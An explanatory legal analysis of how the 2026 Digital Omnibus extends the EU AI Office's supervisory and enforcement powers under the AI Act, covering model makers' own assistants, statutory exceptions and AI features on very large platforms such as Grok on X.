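# The enforcement powers that the 2026 Digital Omnibus added to the EU AI Act

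## How the AI Act was enforced before July 2026 and what the Omnibus added

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires disclosure for systems such as chatbots, and places few requirements on most other AI. A system counts as high-risk if its use appears in Annex III to the Act (recruitment, for example) or if it is tied to a product regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

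In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made the first substantial changes to the AI Act. Their amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is called the Digital Omnibus on AI, or the Omnibus. It is best known for delaying the rules on high-risk systems. It also made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the only supervisor of certain AI systems, with powers to inspect companies, accept binding commitments from them and fine them.

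### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Which authority supervises a company under the Act depends on what the company makes and what it does with it. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks and be built into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. An AI system is the working product. The Act defines it as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A large language model on its own is a model, but it becomes part of a system when a company adds an interface, standing instructions, filters and user accounts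 to make a chat assistant. Thousands of systems from unrelated companies can run on one model.

A provider is anyone who develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, for money or for free. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Suppose a software firm licenses a language model from an AI laboratory, builds a tool for answering complaints, and sells it to an insurer. The laboratory is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the insurer is its deployer. The policyholder who types in a complaint is neither a provider nor a deployer. If the laboratory had built the complaints tool itself, it would be the provider of both the model and the system, and if its own staff also used the tool at work, it would be a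 deployer as well. The Act calls all the businesses in the chain, including importers and distributors, "operators".

### National authorities for systems, the Commission for models

The 2024 Act set up separate enforcement for AI systems and AI models, an arrangement that Marcelin calls hybrid. For systems, every member state had to appoint at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products on the market obey EU rules. The Act took this idea from ordinary product law, along with many of the authorities' powers, which come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the Market Surveillance Regulation. These authorities may demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. The law firm Orrick forecast in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that they would handle most investigations and enforcement actions.

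The Commission alone was responsible for general-purpose models, acting through the AI Office. Under the Act, a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. A third supervisor, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees AI systems that EU institutions use.

Member states were slow to set up national enforcement. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and name a single point of contact. In March 2026, Marcelin found only eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list, and cited researchers who feared that enforcement would be uneven across countries.

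The original Article 75(1) made one exception to the division. If the same provider developed both a system and the general-purpose model underneath it, the AI Office "shall have powers to monitor and supervise compliance of that AI system", in the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*. For that purpose, it had all the powers of a market surveillance authority.

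Nothing in the paragraph excluded the national authorities. The drafters probably had a single supervisor in mind, because Recital 161, part of the explanatory preamble, stated the aim of avoiding overlapping competences and left national authorities responsible "in all other cases". But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and the operative text contained no rule of exclusivity. The paragraph also did not mention corporate groups. If one subsidiary trained the model and a sister company sold the assistant, it was arguable that there were two providers and that the exception did not apply. AI features inside large online platforms were not covered either, unless the platform company had made the model.

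The last gap was procedural, as the AI Office would have had to use tools designed for national product inspectors. CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide to the original Act, noted that the AI Office lacked specific investigative powers like those the Commission has under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and Digital Markets Act, which covers dominant digital companies. The AI Act had a separate article on Commission fines for model providers. For AI systems, it required member states to set the penalties, and Article 75 did not explain how the Commission was to impose one.

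### What the Omnibus changed

The legislators' reasoning starts from what the Commission already does. It supervises general-purpose models, and under the Digital Services Act it supervises the largest platforms. In recitals 31 and 32 of the Omnibus they argue that supervision will be more coherent if the same body also handles the AI systems most closely linked to both. The changes to enforcement are these:

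- The rewritten Article 75 makes the AI Office exclusively competent for systems whose provider, or another company in the same undertaking (a single economic unit, such as a corporate group), also developed the underlying model, and for systems that are or form part of a very large online platform or search engine, with several exceptions for the first group.
- Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can open investigations, demand information, enter and search business premises, and recover its costs from an operator that broke the rules.
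- Article 75b lets it make a company's commitments legally binding and close the case without finding a breach.
- Article 75c sets out how it establishes non-compliance, orders a remedy, and imposes fines or periodic penalty payments, which build up for each day that a company fails to do what it must.
- Article 75d protects the company's rights of defence and its access to the file, and obliges the AI Office to publish its decisions.
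- Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about AI systems through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.
- The amended Article 99 adds certain duties of cooperation between companies in the AI supply chain to those that can lead to a fine, and limits fines for "small mid-cap" companies to the lower of the two statutory maximums.

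The small mid-cap category is new to the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes small mid-caps as companies that are too big to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 75*, shows that two older parts of the article survive. National authorities must still cooperate with the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose system breaks the Act and customers can put that system directly to a high-risk use. An authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can still ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the Office must supply whatever is relevant within 30 days. Legislators also added a line to Article 64 entitling the AI Office to adequate resources,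 but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not itself secure any money.

The same law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Those for Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems tied to Annex I products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators mainly cited delays in setting up national authorities and in producing the technical standards that companies need to show compliance. The AI Office therefore got its powers well before the high-risk requirements, the largest set of duties it will use them to enforce, take effect.

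### Why the new powers date from 2 August 2026

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, the third day after its publication, but Articles 75 to 75d did not apply until 2 August. This is because text that an amending law inserts into an older law starts to apply on the older law's schedule, unless the amendment provides otherwise.

Article 113 sets that calendar. Its original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, sets a general date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. The opening chapters, which contain the definitions, the duty of AI literacy and the prohibitions, applied from 2 February 2025. The parts on notified bodies (the organisations that certify products), general-purpose models, governance and penalties followed on 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines for model providers. One category of high-risk system had a date in 2027.

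Articles 75 to 75d sit in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions. The Omnibus amended the list of exceptions by adding a date for two new prohibitions, replacing the high-risk dates, and making Articles 102 to 110 apply from 27 July 2026. So the legislators specified an immediate start where they wanted one, and they did not specify one for Chapter IX. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also describes 2 August as the starting date for every provision that did not already apply or have a later date. *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026), from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the new powers as applicable from 2 August and treats the days before as a grace period.

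Before July 2026, the division of labour described above had mostly not taken effect. The original Article 75(1), which was also part of Chapter IX, never applied, because the Omnibus replaced it six days before its starting date. The chapter on penalties had applied since August 2025, so a well-prepared member state could perhaps have punished a prohibited practice under its own rules, but the Act's provisions on market surveillance by national authorities did not yet apply. The Commission dates the start of enforcement, by both the AI Office and national authorities, to 2 August 2026 in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

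### Which duties authorities can enforce now

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Applies from | Enforceable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 | Yes |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before that first date | Yes, for the newer models |
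| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Machine-readable marking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 (Article 50(2)) | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | No |
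| Steps to bring older high-risk systems for public authorities into line | 2 August 2030 | No |

The literacy duty is the weakest of those in force. Companies once had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Under the new text, they must "take measures to support" its development but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes the duty as shifting towards the Commission and the member states, who must support companies' efforts. That description slightly overstates the change, because the first paragraph of the new Article 4 still binds providers and deployers.

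The transparency rules matter more in practice because they cover so many products. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), Article 50 requires providers of chatbots to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, and must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Only the marking duty had a transition period, which ended on 2 December. A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

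The two new bans took effect the day that transition ended. They cover providers whose systems are intended to generate the forbidden material, and providers whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly generate it because they lack adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

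The delay also appears to leave some of the AI Office's new functions with nothing to apply to until December 2027. Under Article 75, the Office receives reports of serious incidents involving the high-risk systems it supervises, and it is responsible for assessing some of those systems before they go on sale. Both functions depend on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, which are among the provisions the Omnibus postponed.

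### How law firms presented the package

Most advice to companies in the summer of 2026 put the delays first. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) called the extended deadlines the "most significant change for the majority of businesses" and covered the AI Office last of nine items. Orrick ranked the deadlines first of eight changes and centralised enforcement seventh, though it mentioned inspections and the recovery of costs. Wilson Sonsini led with enforcement, but mainly the Commission's powers over models, and treated the Omnibus as a source of postponements. The legal news site National Law Review also began with the deadlines in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but gave the AI Office its own section, comparing the new powers to those of European competition regulators and warning readers against treating the law as a general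 pause.

The usual order makes sense for most clients, because far more businesses buy or build recruitment and credit-scoring tools than train general-purpose models or run platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU. For a company that sells an assistant built on its own model, the order is closer to the reverse. The delay helps it only if the assistant has a high-risk use, while its transparency duties have applied and its new supervisor has been in place since 2 August.

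## An assistant built by the company that made its model

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Le Chat are consumer assistants whose makers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI) also train the underlying language models. Article 75(1)(a) was written mainly for such products. Slides on the Commission's proposal, in a Council of the EU document, give ChatGPT as the example.

The Omnibus rewrote the paragraph so that the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the system is based on a general-purpose model, the same provider or undertaking developed both, and none of four exceptions applies.

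### Is the assistant based on a general-purpose model?

The models behind the four chat assistants are plainly general-purpose. They write, translate and program, and other companies build products on them.

Article 75(1)(a) covers any AI system based on a general-purpose model, including a system with only one use. It is not limited to "general-purpose AI systems", the Act's term for products that serve many purposes. If OpenAI sold a tool that only sorted job applications and ran it on one of its own general-purpose models, the tool would meet this condition, as ChatGPT does. A spam filter that Google had trained from scratch for that one task would not meet it, regardless of what other models Google makes.

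The competent authority is harder to identify if an assistant sends simple questions to its maker's own model and difficult ones to a model licensed from a competitor. The AI Office could argue that such a system is based on the maker's model as soon as that model does part of the work. A national authority could answer that the maker did not develop everything the system depends on. The competence is exclusive, so only one of them can have it, but neither the article nor its recitals contain a rule for deciding which.

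### The same provider or the same undertaking

The new wording includes "providers forming part of the same undertaking", which removes the doubt about whether the rule covered groups in which one company trains the model and another sells the assistant.

The Act does not define "undertaking", but EU competition law has a settled test for what counts as a single economic unit. A parent and its subsidiary belong to one undertaking if the parent has decisive influence over how the subsidiary behaves on the market, and the courts presume such influence when the parent owns all or nearly all of the shares. The Commission applies this test in its own antitrust cases and would probably use it here.

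CADE's short summary, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, paraphrases the condition as membership of "the same corporate group". That paraphrase fits wholly owned companies better than joint ventures and minority holdings. A law firm's comparison of the drafts, which the legal news site Mondaq carried in April 2026, suggests that the law's wording was deliberate. Parliament had proposed "group of undertakings" and the Council "same undertaking", and the law uses the Council's phrase.

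Suppose a model maker's wholly owned subsidiary builds a tutoring app on the parent's model and sells it under its own name. The subsidiary is the provider of the app and the parent is the provider of the model. They are different legal persons but one undertaking, so the AI Office supervises the app. If the parent then sells 60% of the subsidiary to a schoolbook publisher, which takes over its management, supervision probably passes to the national authorities, even though the app still runs on the same model. Article 75 has no transitional rule for a change of ownership, so it is unclear what would happen to an investigation the AI Office had already opened.

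Article 75(1)(a) does not cover a similar assistant built by a separate company that licenses the model. Microsoft's Copilot is an example. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, describes Microsoft as the provider of Copilot and OpenAI's GPT-4o as a model that powers it. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, but an investment makes two companies a single undertaking only if it brings decisive influence. If the two are separate undertakings, national authorities supervise a Copilot that runs on an OpenAI model, while the AI Office supervises ChatGPT running on the same model. This could change if Microsoft moved Copilot to a model of its own, or if the rule on very large platforms and search engines applied to Copilot.

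A rebranded assistant falls between these two cases. A bank might commission a finished assistant from a model maker and offer it to customers under the bank's name. The bank is then the provider, because it had the system developed and markets it under its own name. Since the bank did not make the model, that points to national supervision, even though the model maker did all the engineering. The opposite is arguable, because the paragraph refers to who "developed" the model and the system, and in practice one company developed both.

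### The four exceptions

A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the AI Office's competence "exclusive but bounded". Most of the bounds are exceptions to that competence. According to Recital 31 of the Omnibus, the exceptions exist because national authorities should keep their responsibility in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervision. In all the examples in the table, one company made both the model and the system.

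| Exception | National authorities supervise | The AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Systems related to products under Annex I | Diagnostic software that is a medical device | An assistant that answers general health questions |
| Critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2) | A tool meant to shut off a gas supply when it detects a leak | An assistant that drafts a gas company's letters |
| Systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, so far as they fall under Article 74(6) | A bank's own credit-scoring system | The same bank's ordinary customer chatbot |
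| Administration of justice (part of Annex III, point 8) | A tool meant to help judges apply the law to the facts | A research tool for law firms; a tool meant to influence voters |

The voter tool is in the right-hand column because point 8 of Annex III covers both justice and democratic processes, and the exception excludes only justice.

None of the four exceptions fits an ordinary consumer assistant. The Annex III categories depend on a system's intended purpose. The Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. So if a power station's engineers start asking Le Chat how to balance the grid, Mistral AI keeps the same supervisor. But the power company may become a provider itself if it changes the assistant's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

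#### How far the product exception reaches

The first exception covers systems "related to products covered by" the laws in Annex I. It does not depend on a system's intended purpose or on whether the system is high-risk. One of those laws is the Radio Equipment Directive, which applies to almost anything with a wireless connection, including phones and smart speakers. On a broad reading, an assistant built into a smart speaker is related to a covered product, so national authorities supervise it.

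That reading is too broad. People use most consumer assistants on phones, so the exception would remove the products that the rule exists to cover. A narrower reading, which limits the exception to AI that bears on matters the product law regulates, fits the stated purpose of preserving sectoral supervision. The Omnibus also adds to Article 6 that a product does not count as high-risk merely because it needs outside testing for radio interference. That provision concerns classification, not supervision, but it shows that the legislators did not regard every radio device as a safety matter for the AI Act. The exception is harder to rule out for a toy with a built-in chat assistant, because Annex I also includes toy safety law and the assistant is a large part of what the child plays with.

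#### The reference to Article 74(6)

The third exception has a drafting problem. It lists systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide, but only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", which concerns only financial institutions. That paragraph makes the national financial supervisor responsible for high-risk systems that regulated institutions market or use in direct connection with financial services. Article 74(8) covers police and border systems and requires member states to appoint a data protection authority or a body that meets comparable conditions.

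Read literally, the exception does not apply to a police force that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to build a system for judging the reliability of evidence. A law enforcement authority provides the system, but the system does not fall under Article 74(6), so the AI Office supervises it. However, this reading leaves the mention of police and border authorities without any effect, a result that courts usually try to avoid.

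The "insofar as" condition seems to apply to the whole list, because "those AI systems" most naturally refers to all of it. If the condition applied only to financial institutions, everything that police and border authorities provide would be exempt, including a chatbot for booking appointments.

Alternatively, the legislators may have meant to refer to Article 74(6) and (8) together. The evidence tool would then be exempt and the appointments chatbot would not. This reading fits the aim of Recital 31 best. It also matches how the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the original Act, listing financial institutions and law enforcement together as areas where a separate authority may check high-risk systems. But it requires words that the legislators did not adopt, and adding them by formal correction would be safer than by interpretation. Few police forces train general-purpose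 models, so the question may stay theoretical for some time.

The words "provided by" matter more in practice. CADE describes the exception as covering systems "used for" law enforcement and border management, but under the adopted text the exception depends on who provides the system. If a model maker sells police forces an analysis tool based on its own model, the provider is a company, so the exception does not apply and the AI Office supervises that company. Under CADE's description, a national authority would supervise it. The wording of the law clearly supports supervision by the AI Office in this case, although that result conflicts somewhat with the idea of leaving sensitive sectors to their usual supervisors.

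### When the AI Office also supervises the user

A business that uses an assistant at work is a deployer and has a few duties of its own. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. When Anthropic's staff use Claude at work, Anthropic is both provider and deployer, and the AI Office supervises it in both roles. When an insurer's staff use Claude, the AI Office supervises Anthropic and a national authority supervises the insurer.

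One piece of content can therefore fall under two authorities. Suppose an advertising agency uses Gemini to make a realistic fake video of a politician and publishes it without a label. Google, as provider, must ensure the file carries a machine-readable mark, and the AI Office enforces that duty. The agency, as deployer, must disclose that the video is a deepfake, and the authority in its country enforces the disclosure duty. A private person who makes such a video for fun is not a deployer, so the disclosure duty does not apply to them.

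Article 75 mentions only providers and deployers. Importers and distributors also have duties under the Act when a system is high-risk, and national authorities appear to still supervise them even when the AI Office supervises the system's provider.

### One supervisor in place of 27

The most visible change for the maker of an assistant is that it answers to fewer authorities. Otherwise, an assistant on sale throughout the EU could have faced a market surveillance authority in each of the 27 member states, and those authorities could have disagreed on, for example, how prominently a chatbot must tell people that it is a machine. The aims listed in the Commission's slides in the Council of the EU document include fewer exchanges of information between layers of government and more coherent application of the rules.

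The AI Office's exclusive supervision covers only obligations under the AI Act, so data protection and consumer authorities keep their powers over the same assistant. It also applies to individual systems, not to the whole company. A model maker with a consumer assistant and a certified medical product deals with the AI Office for the assistant and with national authorities for the medical product.

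Concentrating supervision in the AI Office also has a disadvantage for the company. The Office already supervises the company's model, so a question about the assistant's harmful answers can lead directly to the model's testing and training records. Article 75a limits the use of information from these proceedings to "the purpose of this Regulation", but the rules on models are in the same Regulation, so the restriction does not appear to stop the Office from using information from one case in the other.

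The Omnibus allows but does not require the AI Office to set up an EU-level regulatory sandbox for the systems it supervises. A sandbox is a supervised environment for testing a system before its release. Start-ups and other small and mid-sized companies would have priority, which could benefit smaller model makers.

### Reporting serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. The Act's definition covers a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider normally reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened. The new Article 75(1a) requires a provider supervised by the AI Office to report to that office instead.

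The time limits are the same as for other providers. A provider must report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. This may leave a gap. If a company with a representative in Ireland has an incident in Portugal, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. The paragraph does not mention the Portuguese authority, which would have received the report directly under the ordinary rule, although nothing prevents the AI Office from informing it too.

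The reporting duty under Article 75(1a) applies only to high-risk systems. If a user came to serious harm after long conversations with an ordinary chatbot, the article would not require a report, even after the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The provider might still have to report the event under the separate rules for models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Wilson Sonsini lists tracking and reporting serious incidents among those rules.

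### A biometric system and its assessment before sale

Some high-risk systems need an independent check, called a third-party conformity assessment, before they go on the market. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require one, as Recital 43 of the Omnibus confirms. Products under Annex I can also require one, but they are exempt from Article 75(1)(a). So for companies that build on their own models, the new procedure in Article 75(1e) can currently apply only to biometric systems.

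Suppose that the maker of an assistant turns its voice mode into a call-centre product that infers from callers' voices whether they are angry or afraid. Inferring emotions from biometric data is emotion recognition, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists among the high-risk uses, along with remote biometric identification and biometric categorisation. The page also lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the prohibited practices, so the company must keep the product from being used on the call centre's staff.

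Under Article 43, a provider may assess its own biometric system if it fully applies harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. If no suitable standards exist, or if the provider applies them only in part, an outside assessor, called a notified body, must assess the system. The standards are late, so makers of biometric products cannot count on being allowed to assess their products themselves.

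Under Article 75(1e), the provider applies to the Commission instead of choosing and hiring a notified body itself, as it normally would. The Commission is responsible for the assessment and must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. It can withdraw the task at once if the body performs it badly. The provider pays the body directly. Article 75(1e) doesn't set a fee scale or a deadline for the Commission to appoint a body.

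There may also be few notified bodies to appoint. A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, and its designation must cover the type of system. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes to specify what each designation covers. The call-centre product would probably need a body designated for both emotion recognition (AIB 0203) and generative systems and systems based on general-purpose models (AIH 0301). A&O Shearman advises companies to confirm early the capacity of notified bodies for regulated products such as medical devices. That advice seems at least as relevant here.

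The assessment becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027, but a system already lawfully on the market by then can stay there without one until its design changes significantly. CMS recommends this exemption to businesses as a "strategically valuable opportunity". It is probably less useful to the maker of an AI assistant than to the maker of a stable industrial product, because AI companies replace their models often, and putting a new one in the call-centre product could well count as a significant change.

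The arrangement also gives the Commission two roles that the Act otherwise separates. A notified body acting in the Commission's name approves the product, and the AI Office, which is legally the Commission, may later have to decide whether the product broke the rules. An approval does not prevent a later finding of non-compliance, but the company would cite the approval in its defence.

### What law firms advise

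Law firms have published little advice for companies that build assistants on their own models. A&O Shearman comes closest. It tells companies to assess whether the AI Office has exclusive competence over their systems and, if so, to prepare for inspections, binding commitments and fines. It also recommends reviewing contracts between companies in the same group in light of the new duties to cooperate along the supply chain. If one company in the group trains the model and another sells the assistant, the group will also have to establish during that review which company is the provider of each.

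Wilson Sonsini gives more detailed advice, although it writes about the AI Office's powers over models and does not discuss Article 75. It advises model makers to check that their technical documentation, information for downstream companies, copyright policy and summary of training data are complete and consistent with one another. It also advises them to decide in advance who will receive a formal request from the AI Office, who will review the answer and who will check its accuracy, because a wrong answer can itself lead to a fine. For the transparency duties, it says they should determine whether they are the provider, the deployer or both for each system. It adds that a company that does not join the Commission's voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content should document how its own methods meet the law.

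Most of this applies to an assistant with little change. A company that makes both the model and the assistant would be wise to prepare one set of answers, because its description of its safety testing has to be consistent whether the AI Office asks about the model or the product. Wilson Sonsini also reports that, for models, the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail. For systems, the Omnibus allows the AI Office to hold a similar "structured dialogue" before ordering a remedy, but does not require it.

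## AI features inside very large platforms and search engines

Grok is a chat assistant available inside the social network X, and its maker, xAI, belongs to the same corporate group. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person, including a child, and have it produce an undressed or sexualised version. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were made and spread on the platform this way.

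Two EU laws apply to an AI feature inside a very large platform, such as Grok on X. The Digital Services Act regulates X as a platform, and the AI Act regulates Grok as an AI system. The Commission has been responsible for enforcing both since 2 August 2026.

### Where the system runs

Article 75(1)(b), which the European Union added in the Omnibus, gives the AI Office competence over AI systems that "constitute or that are integrated into" a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, regardless of who made the underlying model. For a standalone assistant such as ChatGPT, the AI Office's competence does depend on who made the model.

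Both tests place Grok under the AI Office's supervision. The same is true of Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook and Instagram, and of the AI summaries above Google's search results, because each company uses its own models. Point (b) matters more when a platform licenses a model from another company. Microsoft's Bing is a designated search engine, so the AI Office supervises Copilot's answers inside Bing even if an OpenAI model generates them. National authorities would probably still supervise Copilot in Word, even if it runs on the same model.

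The Omnibus does not define "integrated". Recital 32 uses "embedded" instead, which is no more precise. An assistant that answers inside users' threads, as Grok does on X, is clearly integrated. Software that ranks posts or detects spam probably is too, although users never see it. Such software usually meets the Act's definition of an AI system because it infers recommendations or decisions from its input. The AI Office's formal competence over platforms is therefore very broad, but the Act imposes few requirements on an ordinary ranking system.

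App stores are a harder case because Apple's App Store and Google Play are both designated platforms and carry thousands of AI apps. These apps are probably not integrated into the store, since it distributes them but does not help run them. If distribution were enough, the AI Office would supervise almost every AI product with a phone version, and the conditions in point (a) would have little purpose.

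It is also uncertain whether point (b) covers private messaging. The Digital Services Act's platform rules cover services that spread users' content to the public, which a private chat does not do. Point (b) may therefore not cover Meta AI in a private WhatsApp conversation, even though it covers the same assistant on Instagram. The AI Office supervises the assistant in both places because Meta made the model, but the exceptions in point (a) could apply only on WhatsApp.

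### Can a chatbot be a designated service?

The word "constitute" covers an AI system that is itself a very large platform or search engine. Recital 32 refers to systems that "qualify" as one, but the article requires a designation. A system with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU is therefore not covered until the Commission designates it.

Vergnolle treats Grok as part of X, or as a system related to it, rather than as a separate designated service. ChatGPT is a stronger candidate for separate designation. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. To decide whether point (b) applies to a chatbot, a company should check the Commission's current public list of designated services rather than rely on user numbers.

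Designation has little effect on who enforces the AI Act for ChatGPT, since the AI Office has jurisdiction anyway. It mainly adds the platform law's duties on risk assessment and audits. Designation matters more for a chatbot whose provider licenses its model from another company, because it moves AI Act supervision from national authorities to the AI Office.

### A credit feature inside a platform

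The four exceptions to the AI Office's competence, for areas such as critical infrastructure and financial institutions, appear in point (a) but not in point (b).

Suppose a very large online marketplace lets customers pay in instalments. A regulated lender in the same group uses an AI system to score the customers' creditworthiness, and the result appears at the checkout. If the lender used the system only in its own app, the national financial supervisor would enforce the AI Act under Article 74(6). If the system is integrated into the marketplace, the AI Office enforces it under point (b).

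Article 74(6) is still in force, however, and contains no exception for platforms, so both authorities could claim the case. The lender could argue that, under Recital 31, national authorities should remain responsible where a sector has its own supervision, and that the same reasoning applies inside a marketplace. The AI Office has the better argument, because its competence is "exclusive" and the legislators wrote an exception for Article 74(6) into point (a) but not into point (b). They would not have needed that exception if Article 74(6) always prevailed.

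The dispute will not matter in practice until December 2027, when the requirements for credit scoring start to apply. Even then, the financial supervisor will keep its powers under banking and consumer credit law. The lender may also be able to avoid the question by sending customers to its own website for the credit check, since it is doubtful that the scoring system would then be integrated into the marketplace.

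A symptom checker that is a medical device falls under national authorities if it is a separate app, even when its maker also trained the model. If it is part of a designated search engine, it appears to fall under the AI Office.

### When the platform is only a deployer

Point (b) can also split supervision of a single feature, because deployers from outside the provider's undertaking stay with national authorities here too.

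If a small Danish company makes an image editor and a very large platform builds it into its service under the Danish company's name, the AI Office supervises the Danish company as the provider of an integrated system. The platform is a deployer from a different undertaking, so a national authority supervises its use of the editor under the AI Act. The Commission supervises the platform's handling of the editor under the Digital Services Act.

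This fits poorly with the reasons Recital 32 gives for central supervision, which are the reach of large platforms and the benefit of enforcing the two laws together. But the last sentence of Article 75(1) is clear, and Recital 31 confirms that other deployers remain under national supervision. If the platform instead offers the editor under its own name, it becomes the provider and the AI Office supervises it.

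### The platform law's risk assessment comes first

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the serious risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children (Article 34). They must do this at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then reduce the risks (Article 35) and pay for an independent audit (Article 37).

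When assessing an AI system inside a platform, the Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act start with the company's own risk assessment, its countermeasures and the audit, which Recital 32 of the Omnibus calls the "first point of entry". They may ask the AI Office for its opinion on any risk assessment made under the AI Act, and on whether one of that Act's prohibitions applies.

The recital adds that this sequence does not affect the AI Office's power to investigate and enforce afterwards. Article 75 sets no sequence, so a platform would be unlikely to defeat an AI Act investigation by arguing that its next audit was still under way. The recital is better read as guidance on where the Commission should normally look first.

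X's reports show how this first check can fail. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. After examining the legal and technical links between the two services, she concluded that all three variants of Grok belonged in the assessment, as part of X or as a related system. X also treated the protection of minors in these reports mainly as a matter of age checks and access controls, and in one report it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

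Omitting Grok from a report does not remove it from the scope of Article 75(1)(b), because integration depends on how the service works, not on how the company describes it. However, the omission leaves the Commission without a self-assessment or audit of Grok to start from.

The Commission can treat a poor risk assessment as a breach in itself. On 3 December 2026, it announced its provisional view that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some of those advertisements use AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. The AI Office does not oversee every tool used to make them, because an image generator that a scammer runs elsewhere is not integrated into Facebook, even if its output appears there.

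### Using information from one case in another

The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. According to Recital 32, it may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees".

The operative text contains only part of this rule. The purpose limit in Article 75a(8) applies to information the AI Office collects under the AI Act, and it does not mention consent. Only the recital covers information passed from a platform investigation to the AI Office. A company would probably still rely on the recital, along with the general principle that an authority should use compulsory powers only for their intended purpose.

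The Commission has been investigating X over Grok under the Digital Services Act since January 2026. If X gave it internal test results during that investigation, the AI Office would need X's agreement to use them as evidence of a breach of the AI Act. Older competition law suggests that the AI Office could instead request the same documents itself. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents obtained in an inspection for a purpose unrelated to that inspection, but could open a new inquiry to verify information it had happened to learn.

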